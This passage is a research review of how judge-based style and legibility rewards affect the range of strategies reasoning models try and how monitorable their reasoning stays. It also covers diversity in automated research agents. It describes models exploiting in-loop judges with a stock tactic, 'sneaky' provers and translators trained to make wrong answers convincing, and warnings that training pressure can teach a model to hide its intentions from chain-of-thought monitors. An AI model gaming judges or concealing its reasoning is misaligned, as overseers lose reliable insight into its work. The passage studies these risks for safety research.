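| Use of the judge's labels | Add a bonus to correct solutions | Scale the advantage from the outcome reward | Multiply a set's average outcome reward |
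| Who counted strategies | Held-out judge and in-loop judge | People, on 20 problems | In-loop judge |
| Strategies compared with the untrained model | Fewer | More on 4 problems, equal on 16 | More than at the start of training |
| Strategies compared with GRPO | Fewer, by the held-out judge | No count | More |
| Pass@k compared with GRPO | About the same at 32 | Higher on most budgets | Higher, especially with many attempts |

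The way each method combines the judge's labels with the outcome reward is a better candidate for explaining the pattern than the judge's size, since Orney and colleagues had the smallest judge and still report more strategies. They tested this by training another model with the same judge, starting model and problems, but with a bonus for rare strategies simply added to the outcome reward. The number of strategies stayed roughly flat instead of rising, and the untrained model overtook this one on pass@k at as few as 32 attempts. Lee and colleagues also added their bonus to the reward, but they gave it only for correct solutions, while Orney and colleagues gave it for wrong ones as well.

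When every rollout succeeds, an added bonus has the same weakness as an added style score. Suppose eight correct solutions all use algebra, but the judge mistakenly puts two of them in a separate category because of their notation. Standard GRPO normalisation then gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, however small the bonus is. Under Hu and colleagues' formula, all eight get zero because their outcome rewards are equal, so the judge's mistake has no effect. This explanation fits Poly-EPO less well, because its judge also determines the advantages when every rollout succeeds. However, its published formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences stay small.

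The choice of problems may matter too. Lee and colleagues counted strategies only on problems that every 3B model could solve at least 16 times in 64 attempts, while the pass@k gains in the other two studies come largely from hard competition problems. The results wouldn't conflict if a model lost strategies on manageable problems but still found more solutions to hard ones, which could happen. Lee and colleagues also stopped at pass@32, near where Hu and colleagues' gains become clearest.

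The studies also trained for different lengths of time. Lee and colleagues used 100 steps, while Orney and colleagues made two passes through their problems, or roughly 830 steps. But Lee and colleagues' judges swapped places within the first few steps, so a longer run wouldn't have avoided the problem. It would be more useful to have a held-out judge count the strategies in equal numbers of correct solutions from the models trained by Hu and colleagues and by Orney and colleagues. Until someone does that, the best evidence that their methods widened the range of strategies is pass@k, which is an indirect measure.

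### When the held-out judge is fooled too

A held-out judge can catch exploitation only if it doesn't share the in-loop judge's weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a cautionary example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study of general requests with no simple outcome check, such as essay questions. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores and used these as in-loop judges to train three other models, with gpt-oss-120b as the held-out judge.

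Some in-loop judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most trained models eventually received close to the maximum score from their in-loop judge. When the judge scored immediately, the held-out scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. When the judge reasoned first, the held-out scores kept rising, which would normally mean the answers were improving.

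The researchers read 100 answers from one of these models and found that it consistently used the same tactic to win the judges' approval without answering the requests better. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. In a creative writing test, GPT-4.1 chose this model's output over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a judge that scored immediately with the help of a rubric reached 89.7, and a judge that reasoned first reached 89.3. Held-out scores fell for models trained with the immediate judge but not for those trained with the reasoning judge, a difference that testing the judges beforehand wouldn't have revealed. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own written reasoning, so they may have picked up its blind spots along with its standards. When reasoning judges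 were trained without those examples, the held-out scores of the models they rated fell too.

These judges rated overall quality rather than style, and Liu, Yu and colleagues didn't count strategies. But a model that uses the same tactic for many requests is presumably trying far fewer strategies than before. An outcome reward would limit this damage. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a solution earned the judge's bonus only if its answer was correct, so the model could exploit the judge only through how it wrote correct solutions.

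In a study of style rewards, if a held-out judge counts fewer strategies, as GPT-5.2 did, but the in-loop judge does not, there is good reason to suspect exploitation. Agreement between the judges that no strategies were lost is weaker evidence, because both may be wrong.

### Rewarding ratings of research ideas

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Thinker to propose a follow-up idea to a given paper. The reward comes from a second model, Scientific Judge, trained to predict which of two papers from the same field and period has more citations. The judge sees only titles, abstracts and dates. Its most accurate version was right on 82.7% of pairs, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, and its accuracy was about the same on papers published after its training data.

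During training, Scientific Judge compares each idea in a group with all the others, and the idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Nobody carries out the ideas, so there is no outcome reward, and an idea that would work still gets a low reward if the judge prefers most of the others.

A reward of this kind depends only on rank. If the judge ranks eight ideas consistently, the normalised advantages run from +1.53 for the first to −1.53 for the last, however strong or slight its preferences are. A type of idea that usually comes last therefore usually receives the largest penalty. The judge's preferences also go beyond wording. In one published example, it favoured a paper on optimisation algorithms over one on generating training data, partly because it considered the subject more enduring. Training on such preferences can therefore reward changes in a model's topics and methods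 as well as its prose.

In the main reported result, other models judged Scientific Thinker's ideas to have more potential impact than those of the model before training. Scientific Thinker could win more of these comparisons even if it proposed the same kind of idea for every paper, so the result isn't evidence about the range of strategies it tries. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) trained a model on a learned measure of impact and found a similar improvement. Several evaluators, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, preferred that model's ideas to those of both a baseline and a model trained only on examples, but these preferences have the same limitation.

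Li and colleagues came closer to a style reward by training an idea generator with separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that, in their experiments, raising the novelty control's weight from 1 to 4 increased the novelty score from 6.4 to 7.3 and reduced the feasibility score from 6.1 to 4.9. The change evidently affected more than how new the ideas sounded, unless the feasibility scorer was also reacting to the wording. But average scores don't show whether the generator explored more strategies or moved to a different narrow set.

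*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) measures the diversity of research ideas after reinforcement learning. Its model was trained to research and write proposals in several steps, with settings for how far each step should depart from the obvious. The version rewarded only for its finished proposal scored 0.943 for diversity of research paradigms, compared with 0.738 for Qwen3-8B without this training, and 0.425 for diversity of contributions, compared with 0.370.

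A simpler system trained on the same reward for finished proposals but varied only the randomness of the model's word choices. It scored 0.792 and 0.339, so its contributions were slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. The same reward can therefore go with more or less variety, depending on how the model searches. In both systems the reward covered the whole proposal, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rating its style.

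## Experiments that train for readable and checkable reasoning

Training experiments provide more evidence on legibility than on any other stylistic property a judge might score. Researchers usually pass a model's reasoning to a second model and reward the first when the second can use it to tell right solutions from wrong ones or to finish the problem. They rarely ask a judge how well the reasoning reads. These experiments report accuracy and some measure of readability, but they don't count the strategies the model tries. The only hint that legibility training makes a model abandon working methods is therefore the loss of accuracy, which can have other causes.

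### Prover-verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* describes experiments at OpenAI with GPT-4 family models on grade-school word problems. The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Later, they became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

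To keep solutions checkable, the researchers had the model (the prover) play a game against a much smaller verifier, typically one with a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has two stages:

- The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from earlier provers.
- The prover trains by reinforcement learning, with an instruction before each problem to be helpful or sneaky. It earns most for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role.

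The next round's verifier also trains on the new sneaky solutions, which makes it harder to fool.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at checking its solutions. By the end, it was much more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions were as legible. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%, a legibility tax of 20 points.

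A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One as large as the prover produced accurate provers, but their solutions were also hard to read. A strong judge used during training may therefore accept reasoning that people can't follow.

The verifier estimates whether a solution is correct rather than judging its style, but its score also ranks correct solutions by how convincing they are. The reward that worked best prioritizes convincingness. For each problem, the training program subtracts the average verifier score from every solution's score. In the helpful role, a solution whose score is still above zero earns that score if it is correct and minus that score if it is wrong. Every other solution earns −1, whether right or wrong.

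Suppose the adjusted scores of four solutions are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The second is wrong and earns −0.5. The third is correct but uses an unusual method that the verifier rates as less convincing, so it earns −1. Training then favors the wrong solution over the correct one. A method that the verifier consistently rates below average would become rarer even if it always worked.

The researchers also tried a reward that avoids this problem by counting the verifier's score only when the answer suits the prover's role. For the helpful prover, this is the same as the earlier remedy of rewarding style only in correct rollouts. This reward worked less well in training, because later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning what makes a solution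 correct. If so, the verifier had become close to a style judge. This problem arises from having a sneaky prover, so it isn't evidence against the remedy in ordinary training.

In a third version, the verifier's score was the whole reward, and the researchers ended each round once the prover's accuracy had fallen below 20%. The drop took more training with later verifiers, but a pilot test found no significant improvement in how well people could check the solutions. Without an outcome reward, a model can learn to convince the checker instead of solving the problem.

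In the experiment, the model trained only for correctness solved each problem in several ways, which may have served as a cross-check. Lee and colleagues found that solving a problem by several methods can improve accuracy. If the legible prover used fewer methods, that could explain part of its lower accuracy, but the researchers don't report how many it used. They also describe the problems as relatively easy, with quite standardised solutions, so the model had few methods to choose from.

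### Separating the solver from the translator

A developer can avoid changing how a model searches by not giving that model legibility training. The OpenAI researchers suggested this, and Kim and Lee tested it with the frozen solver and separate translator described earlier. The solver and translator both started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

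The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer and earns −2 for changing it. In the sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation earns a negative reward if it is more convincing than average, and an even lower reward of −2 if it is less convincing than average. Training can therefore encourage the translator to make mistakes look sound.

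On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model.

The first two figures are almost equal by design, because the translator's instructions include the solver's answer and require the translation to end with it. Their closeness shows that the translator can copy an answer. The method avoids the legibility tax only if the translations are also easy to check, which Kim and Lee did not test with people. They provide sample outputs and observe that the translations became shorter and better structured.

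One of these samples shows how the translations can get worse. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver works out 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. Before training, the translator includes every step. After eight rounds, it gives 42 and 126, leaves out the addition, and answers 168. The sneaky translator's final version contains the same two numbers but answers 126. A reader has to work out the missing step to tell which answer is right.

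The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven because the solver could reason before the translator wrote the final version, whereas the ordinary prover had to reason and present its solution in the same text. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of separate reasoning may be another main cause of the ordinary prover's low accuracy.

With this method, the verifier's scores never affect the solver's parameters, so the solver keeps every strategy it had after outcome training. If it solves the sum-of-squares problem by geometry a tenth of the time, it will continue to do so no matter how low the verifier scores geometric solutions.

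But the reader may never see the geometric argument. Kim and Lee define a faithful translation as one with the same final answer. The instructions also ask for the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on it. If the verifier rates algebra as more convincing, the translator gets a higher reward for replacing the geometric argument with an algebraic one that also arrives at 8. In mathematics this might do little harm, since the new argument could be valid too. In a research project, the reader would get a false account of how the result was reached, and might rely on a method that nobody had tried. To prevent this, a developer could have a separate judge check that the solver's text and the translation use the same strategy, though that judge might also fail to recognise unfamiliar strategies.

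### Rewarding reasoning that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMUL, a method that rewards a model when other models can continue its partial reasoning and reach the same answer. REMUL cuts the model's chain of thought after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three listener models continue from each point. The reward is how many of the nine continuations end with the original model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

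After this training, REMUL separately fine-tunes the model on correct answers. This step scores only the words of the final answer, so it doesn't directly teach any particular reasoning. The researchers trained on 1,250 questions and tested on four other sets of reasoning problems. They also had gpt-oss-20b rate legibility with Emmons and colleagues' rubric, apparently rescaled to 100, but didn't use these ratings in any reward.

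| Training of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, average of four tests | Accuracy, ZebraLogicBench | Legibility, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 32.6% | 93.2 |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 38.3% | 91.1 |
| Listeners only | 48.1% | 28.9% | 94.7 |
| Listeners and correctness in one reward | 49.8% | 33.5% | 93.2 |
| REMUL (listeners, then correct answers) | 53.0% | 35.7% | 94.1 |

Training only for correctness gave the highest average accuracy and the least legible reasoning, and training only for the listeners did the opposite. REMUL achieved most of the gain in both accuracy and legibility, but it was 2.6 points less accurate than training for correctness alone on ZebraLogicBench, by far the largest of the four tests, with 3,259 logic puzzles. The legibility differences were small, and all five versions were easy to read by this measure.

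The listener reward could easily work against unusual strategies. A listener that receives the first quarter of a familiar argument can probably finish it, but it may abandon an unfamiliar one and solve the problem its own way. If that gives the wrong answer, the original model loses reward even if its own answer was right. This might explain some of the drop in accuracy from listener training, but the researchers didn't test it.

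Combining both goals in one reward worked poorly, and the correctness part of the reward stopped improving during training. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict, but the reward's weights may also have contributed. In the published formula, a correct answer adds 3 points, and listeners who reproduce the answer can add up to 9. A wrong answer that every listener reproduces therefore earns more (9) than a correct answer that none of them reproduces (3). Sheng and colleagues' weighting, described earlier, rules out this kind of reversal.

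The closest proxy for the strategies a model tries is a count of expressions such as "Wait", which often mark where it drops one line of reasoning and tries another. REMUL reduced this count by 4% to 16%, depending on the test. The model may have tried fewer approaches within each attempt, or the same ones with less visible hesitation. Its accuracy was higher than before training, so any approaches it dropped were not essential on most of these problems. The count doesn't show whether separate attempts used different strategies.

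### Rewards for short reasoning

Developers can score the length of a model's reasoning with a formula instead of a judge, so length is a useful test of what happens when a model can satisfy a style reward exactly. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes three such formulas. The researchers' company, Gnani.AI, built a model for English and eight Indian languages, and trained an unreleased version on a judge's ratings of its responses. The judge didn't see the model's reasoning, so the company added a separate reward to control the length of the reasoning.

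Their first formula favored the shortest reasoning. The model stopped writing out its reasoning, with average length falling from 6,020 characters to zero, but the judge did not detect this and its score went up. The second formula set a target length and discouraged reasoning that was too short or too long. It made reasoning 60% shorter and lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The formula they adopted penalizes only reasoning above a generous limit, which preserved the judge's scores without encouraging a particular length.

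The adopted formula works like the threshold described earlier, because it treats all methods that fit within the limit the same. The other two formulas discourage methods that need more writing than the alternatives, and they discourage trying one approach and then another. A judge that rewarded brevity would have a similar effect, unless it also marked down reasoning that was too short to follow.

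A length limit can also lead a model to new strategies. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter puzzles, the model learned to combine steps because its old method no longer fit within the limit. It could get the outcome reward only by using a shorter method that worked. A bonus for brevity, by contrast, rewards shorter text even when no shorter method exists.

Short reasoning can be hard for other models to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer openings of 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the 12 and among the more concise, but its reasoning was the second least useful to the small models. Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning was the most useful, though it was among the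 longest and most repetitive.

Across models and tasks, accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with this usefulness, which hardly changed when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. The models differ in many ways besides their training, so the comparison can't show that training for accuracy makes reasoning less useful, but it does show that brevity and checkability are separate goals. *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor for misbehaviour.

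### What a loss of accuracy can mean

If legibility training makes a model less accurate, the model may have lost strategies, or it may have kept them all but use them less reliably. Single-attempt scores can't distinguish the two, and either could explain the gap between 80% and 60% in the prover-verifier game. If training made every attempt less reliable, so that the model had a 60% chance on each problem, eight attempts would solve 99.9% of the problems. If training instead removed the only method that worked on 40% of the problems, and the model always solved the rest, eight attempts would still solve only 60%.

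The OpenAI researchers sampled up to 2,560 solutions per test problem, which would be enough for such a comparison. They used these solutions to test how well the verifier could pick a correct one from sets in which half were correct. The sets leave out any problem that the prover never solved, which is where a lost strategy would be visible.

Repeated attempts don't settle every case either. A model that writes too little to finish a long calculation may fail every time, even though it still chooses the right method. This could explain the 25-point loss on AIME, since the reasoning had become so much shorter. Or the model may no longer have had room to try a second approach after the first failed. Raj and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

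Competing goals may also lower accuracy. In the prover-verifier game, one model was trained to write both correct solutions, as the "helpful" prover, and deliberately wrong ones, as the "sneaky" prover, depending on the instruction. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped toward the end of each round, and the OpenAI researchers suggest this may be because the two provers share parameters. If so, some of the lost accuracy comes from training the sneaky role rather than from training for legibility.

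In REMUL, listener training gave an average accuracy of 48.1%, and a separate step of fine-tuning only on final answers raised it to 53.0%. If listener training had removed essential strategies, this step would probably not have brought them back. A conflict between goals fits the recovery better, although the average could also have risen because the model improved on some problems while still lacking strategies for others.

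The balance between goals can also shift without the developer noticing, giving a style judge more influence than the settings suggest. In another run, Raj and colleagues assigned 70% of the problems to their judge and 30% to a program that checked answers. Their training software discarded groups in which every attempt got the same reward. This removed 35% to 49% of the checked groups, because their attempts were all correct or all wrong. It removed no judged groups, so the judge's actual share of training was about 80%.

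They also added a safeguard against GRPO magnifying tiny differences in style. When a group's standard deviation is below 0.05, their software divides by 0.05 instead. In the earlier group of 16 correct rollouts, a style gap of 0.01 would then give the disliked rollout an advantage of −0.19 instead of −3.87. A gap of 0.4 would still give −3.87, because the standard deviation is already above 0.05.

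Accuracy can also change because a model presents its answers differently, which doesn't require a different strategy. After training on their judge's ratings, Raj and colleagues' model lost 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a short extract from a text. It still included the right words about as often as before, but it put them in a sentence, and the scoring formula penalized the extra words. In their released model, trained on outcomes alone, accuracy on 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8%. They calculate that 94% of this gain came from the model more often putting its answer in the required box.

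Of these studies, Raj and colleagues' comes closest to identifying the cause of a change in accuracy, but only for the effect of presentation. Kim and Lee's design rules out any effect of legibility training on the solver's strategies, but they don't explain why the ordinary game did so much worse. No study here separates the effect of lost strategies from the effects of both shorter reasoning and competing goals.

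Unchanged accuracy isn't proof that a model kept its strategies either. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, models trained with bonuses for distinct strategies used fewer strategies than under GRPO but were slightly more accurate.

Reasoning may even become more readable because it becomes less varied. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on outcome reward alone can make reasoning easier to monitor. Response entropy fell as monitorability improved, and the paper suggests that the model was settling into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. Entropy can also fall because the wording becomes more uniform, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model tried fewer strategies. If a model trained with a legibility judge becomes both more readable and less varied, some of each change might have happened without the judge.

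### Reasoning and its written account

All of these experiments score the text of the reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The text is still valuable for safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *CoT Monitoring* warns that too much training pressure on visible reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions.

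OpenAI therefore tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which rules out the most direct form of style reward. It accidentally graded them while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those models, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Monitorability can also vary between models for other reasons. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for Astra, a newer OpenAI model, as reporting lower monitorability than in earlier models.

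OpenAI has also found that current models struggle to deliberately control their chains of thought. A style reward applied to the chain of thought might therefore be more likely to change the reasoning itself than one applied to the finished solution, which a model can reword freely. This is uncertain, because training could teach models a kind of control they don't show when merely asked.

*Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* offers an alternative to rating how reasoning reads. It gives two conditions for successful monitoring: the reasoning must contain enough information about the property of interest, such as whether the output is harmful, and the monitor must be able to extract it. One proposed training objective addresses the first condition without a judge, by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output. The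 measure is conditional mutual information,

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C),

where X is the question, C the chain of thought, Y the output and H the uncertainty in bits. It measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will answer.

Suppose a model answers the sum-of-squares problem with 8 half the time and 10 the other half. Someone who sees only the question has one bit of uncertainty about the model's answer. Reasoning that always makes clear which answer will follow provides the full bit, while reasoning that reads the same in both cases provides none. A geometric argument that leads clearly to 8 provides as much information as an algebraic one, so the formula does not favor the familiar method.

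The objective doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because the reasoning can contain the information in a form that a person can't follow. A developer who also wants readable text would still need a checker or a translator, and the choice between methods could again depend on what convinces the checker.

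## Observations of automated researchers: whether a narrower search misses better methods

Narrowing the range of strategies a model tries does harm only if it removes one that would have done better than those that remain. Tests of trained models rarely show whether this happened, because nobody runs the missing strategy. AI agents that propose and test research methods provide better evidence, because every idea gets a measured result and experimenters can widen or narrow the search to see whether the results change.

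In these experiments, the searches narrowed because of the agents' own habits, or because experimenters changed the instructions or banned certain methods. None of the experiments trained an agent on a judge's rating of style, so they can show what agents miss when they search narrowly, but not how much a style reward would narrow the search.

### Nine agents on one problem

In their weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues ran teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel. The main task was to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, using only the error-prone labels of a much smaller model. The score is 0 if the larger model does no better than the smaller one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days,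 for about $18,000.

Each agent on one team received a different, loosely worded research direction, while the other team's agents chose their own. The agents without directions soon converged on a few types of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The agents with directions continued to try a wider range of methods, improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

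This is the clearest case of a wider search producing better results, but the evidence comes from only one team of each kind. Besides keeping the agents apart, the directions may have helped by pointing them to promising methods.

The directions had to be loose, because the agents did much worse in development runs where the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool again leaned toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed when the agents tried them. A judge that rates proposals before anyone runs them could easily reward the same ideas.

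Wen and colleagues call a few of the successful ideas alien, and their example is Overlap Density, which recovered 0.75 of the gap. It chooses which of the weak model's labels to trust. The strong model first represents each training example as a list of numbers, so that similar examples lie close together. An example then scores higher if:

- a simple classifier can predict its weak label from those numbers;
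- its nearest neighbours have the same weak label;
- it lies in a crowded region;
- the weak model is moderately unsure of the label.

The method keeps the top-scoring half and trains the strong model only on those examples. The agents explained the last criterion in their notes by saying that very confident labels may come from shortcuts and very uncertain ones from noise. A more conventional method, which starts with the labels the weak model is most confident about and then adds the rest, recovered 0.68.

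Overlap Density is unusual, but its steps are easy to explain, so a reward for familiarity would probably discourage it, while a reward for legibility might not. Losing this one method wouldn't have lowered the team's best score. But the researchers had expected many of the successful directions to fail, so a judge that rated directions as they did could have blocked several good methods.

This is the background to the researchers' suggestion that diversity may be enough without taste. The comparison between the two teams gives that view some support. The researchers' example of an elegant method losing to self-distillation is weaker evidence because they don't report how the two methods compared. One agent's elegant method, which estimates the probability that each label is correct, recovered 0.78.

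### Ten problems and 1,601 methods

In the follow-up study, Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each of three to five safety benchmarks, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks therefore scored zero overall.

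The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and most teams settled on one way of training. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature, which the agents could consult throughout.

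The agents could still change course. On two of the ten problems, they switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, when it began to score better. The categories are also broad, and much of the search took place within one family. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of the methods also used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state in a chosen direction. The winning method used it to create a less sycophantic teacher model.

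Across the ten problems, the diversity of methods stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that breadth of exploration doesn't correlate with performance. The trend is weak evidence for this, because the best score so far can't fall and usually rises during a run whether the search is wide or narrow. A better test compares wide and narrow searches on the same problem.

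They ran such a test on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Seven teams started without a human idea, seven started with the same human idea for all five agents, and seven started with a different human idea for each agent. Neither kind of guidance helped. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

However, the different ideas made the search more varied only at first. Teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with one shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, the entropy of a team that uses one family 92% of the time and another 8%. The experiment therefore shows that a varied start didn't help, but it gives little evidence about a search that stays varied, as the search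 did when Wen and colleagues assigned directions.

Banning methods gives more direct evidence of how much losing a strategy can worsen results. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search but restricted how the agents could train the model.

| Training methods allowed | Best share of possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, free choice of data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
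| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation with a KL term | 18.7% |
| No special restriction | 26.4% |

The lowest-scoring agents tried more methods than those in any other run, so extra attempts didn't make up for the missing strategy. Each row is a single run, and the researchers didn't test these winning methods outside the benchmarks used in the search, but the drop from 26.4% to 4.5% is still large.

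These runs also make the agents' agreement on self-distillation look sensible, because an agent that has compared results has good reason to concentrate on what works. A style judge rates a method without regard to its results, so training on its ratings can make a strategy rare before anyone knows whether it works.

### Accepting only surprising ideas

Chen and colleagues also did new runs on sycophancy and power seeking in which agents could train only with methods that a judge rated above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated every proposal from 1 to 100 on how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would be to think of it.

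The judge searched the web and had to name the papers it compared with the proposal. Before giving a high score, it had to look for earlier work that undercut the proposal's claim to novelty. It rated only the core mechanism, meaning the training signal, the objective and how the agent built the data. It ignored complexity, new applications of known methods, and whether the method would work. It is a style judge in this report's sense because it rates the kind of thinking rather than its success.

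| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winner, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winner, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with filter | Higher | About the same |
| Behavioural audit with filter | Worse | Much better |

The filter itself explains part of the rise in novelty, since every winner had to pass it. Agents could also resubmit as often as they liked, so some proposals may have passed because of better wording or a lucky rating. The novelty scores all come from language models, and judges made errors about novelty in earlier studies, so it would help to know whether experts would also find these methods surprising.

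The behavioural audits used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke a failure and a judge scores the conversation. On power seeking, the novel method was far safer than the ordinary winner in conversations of every length tested, although the two scored about the same on the benchmarks. This is probably the best example in either study of a narrow search missing a better method.

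On sycophancy, the novel method did better on the benchmarks but was only slightly safer than the untrained model in the audits. An unfamiliar method may be more likely to score well because of some quirk of the benchmarks, since nobody has tested it elsewhere. Each problem had only one filtered run, so chance could also explain either result.

The filter only selects ideas and doesn't train the agent, so the agent would go back to its usual proposals if the researchers removed it. Training on the same ratings would change the agent's probabilities, and over many updates the agent could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The experiment suggests that a preference for novelty can lead to good methods, but training on that preference is riskier than using it as a filter.

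A system can also produce more novel ideas without a filter. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) presents the Creative AI Researcher, which develops each proposal over several rounds. Its methods got higher novelty ratings than those from a single prompt or from The AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. When an agent ran the ideas on two benchmarks, they also won more pairwise comparisons than ideas from any other AI method tested. The more novel ideas still worked, though the systems differ in other ways, so novelty may not be the reason.

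### Readable write-ups as an entry requirement

Chen and colleagues required agents to describe their methods legibly but did not reward them for legibility. Before training with a method, an agent had to write a short paper giving the method's motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work.

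This works like the threshold described earlier, because an agent gains nothing by writing more clearly than the monitor requires. The agents still found methods that improved the benchmark scores on all ten problems. But every team worked under the rule, so the study can't show whether the rule discouraged any methods. Requiring five references might favour methods with close precedents.

Favoring known methods could even improve the average result. In sycophancy runs without internet access, agents with a prepared literature review reached 29.4% of the possible improvement, and agents without one reached 20.7%. But the researchers warn that repeated runs can differ by more than this gap.

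A judge that rewards legibility or brevity may also favour simple methods. In the follow-up study, methods became more complex during every run, and complex methods tended to score higher. Much of this link arose because later methods were both more complex and better. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link weakened or reversed. Wen and colleagues similarly found that complexity rose at first and then levelled off while scores kept improving. A mild preference for simplicity might therefore lower scores only slightly on these tasks, although neither study tested such a preference.

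### Making an agent's ideas more alike

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of diversity in research agents. It covers about 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 machine learning competitions in which an agent can earn a medal by matching good human entries. It measures diversity as the entropy of the model architectures an agent planned to use in up to five initial ideas per run.

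Diversity correlated with the share of attempts that won medals, at 0.57. But the agents formed two groups. Those using OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss models planned 3.5 architectures per task on average and won more medals, while those using three other models planned 2.8. A more capable model could both plan more varied architectures and program better, so the correlation doesn't show that diversity caused the success.

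Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore changed how varied one model's ideas were, using DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the tasks. They altered the normal prompt, which asked for varied ideas of increasing complexity, to ask for similar ideas and dropped the guidance on complexity. The share of tasks on which the agent's first five ideas used at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search procedure and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

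About half of this fall came from two text-normalisation competitions, where the agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to use the language model T5 and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but their more varied ideas gave them other methods to use when they couldn't implement it. The rest of the fall, roughly three to four percentage points, might come from less exploration or from the missing guidance on complexity.

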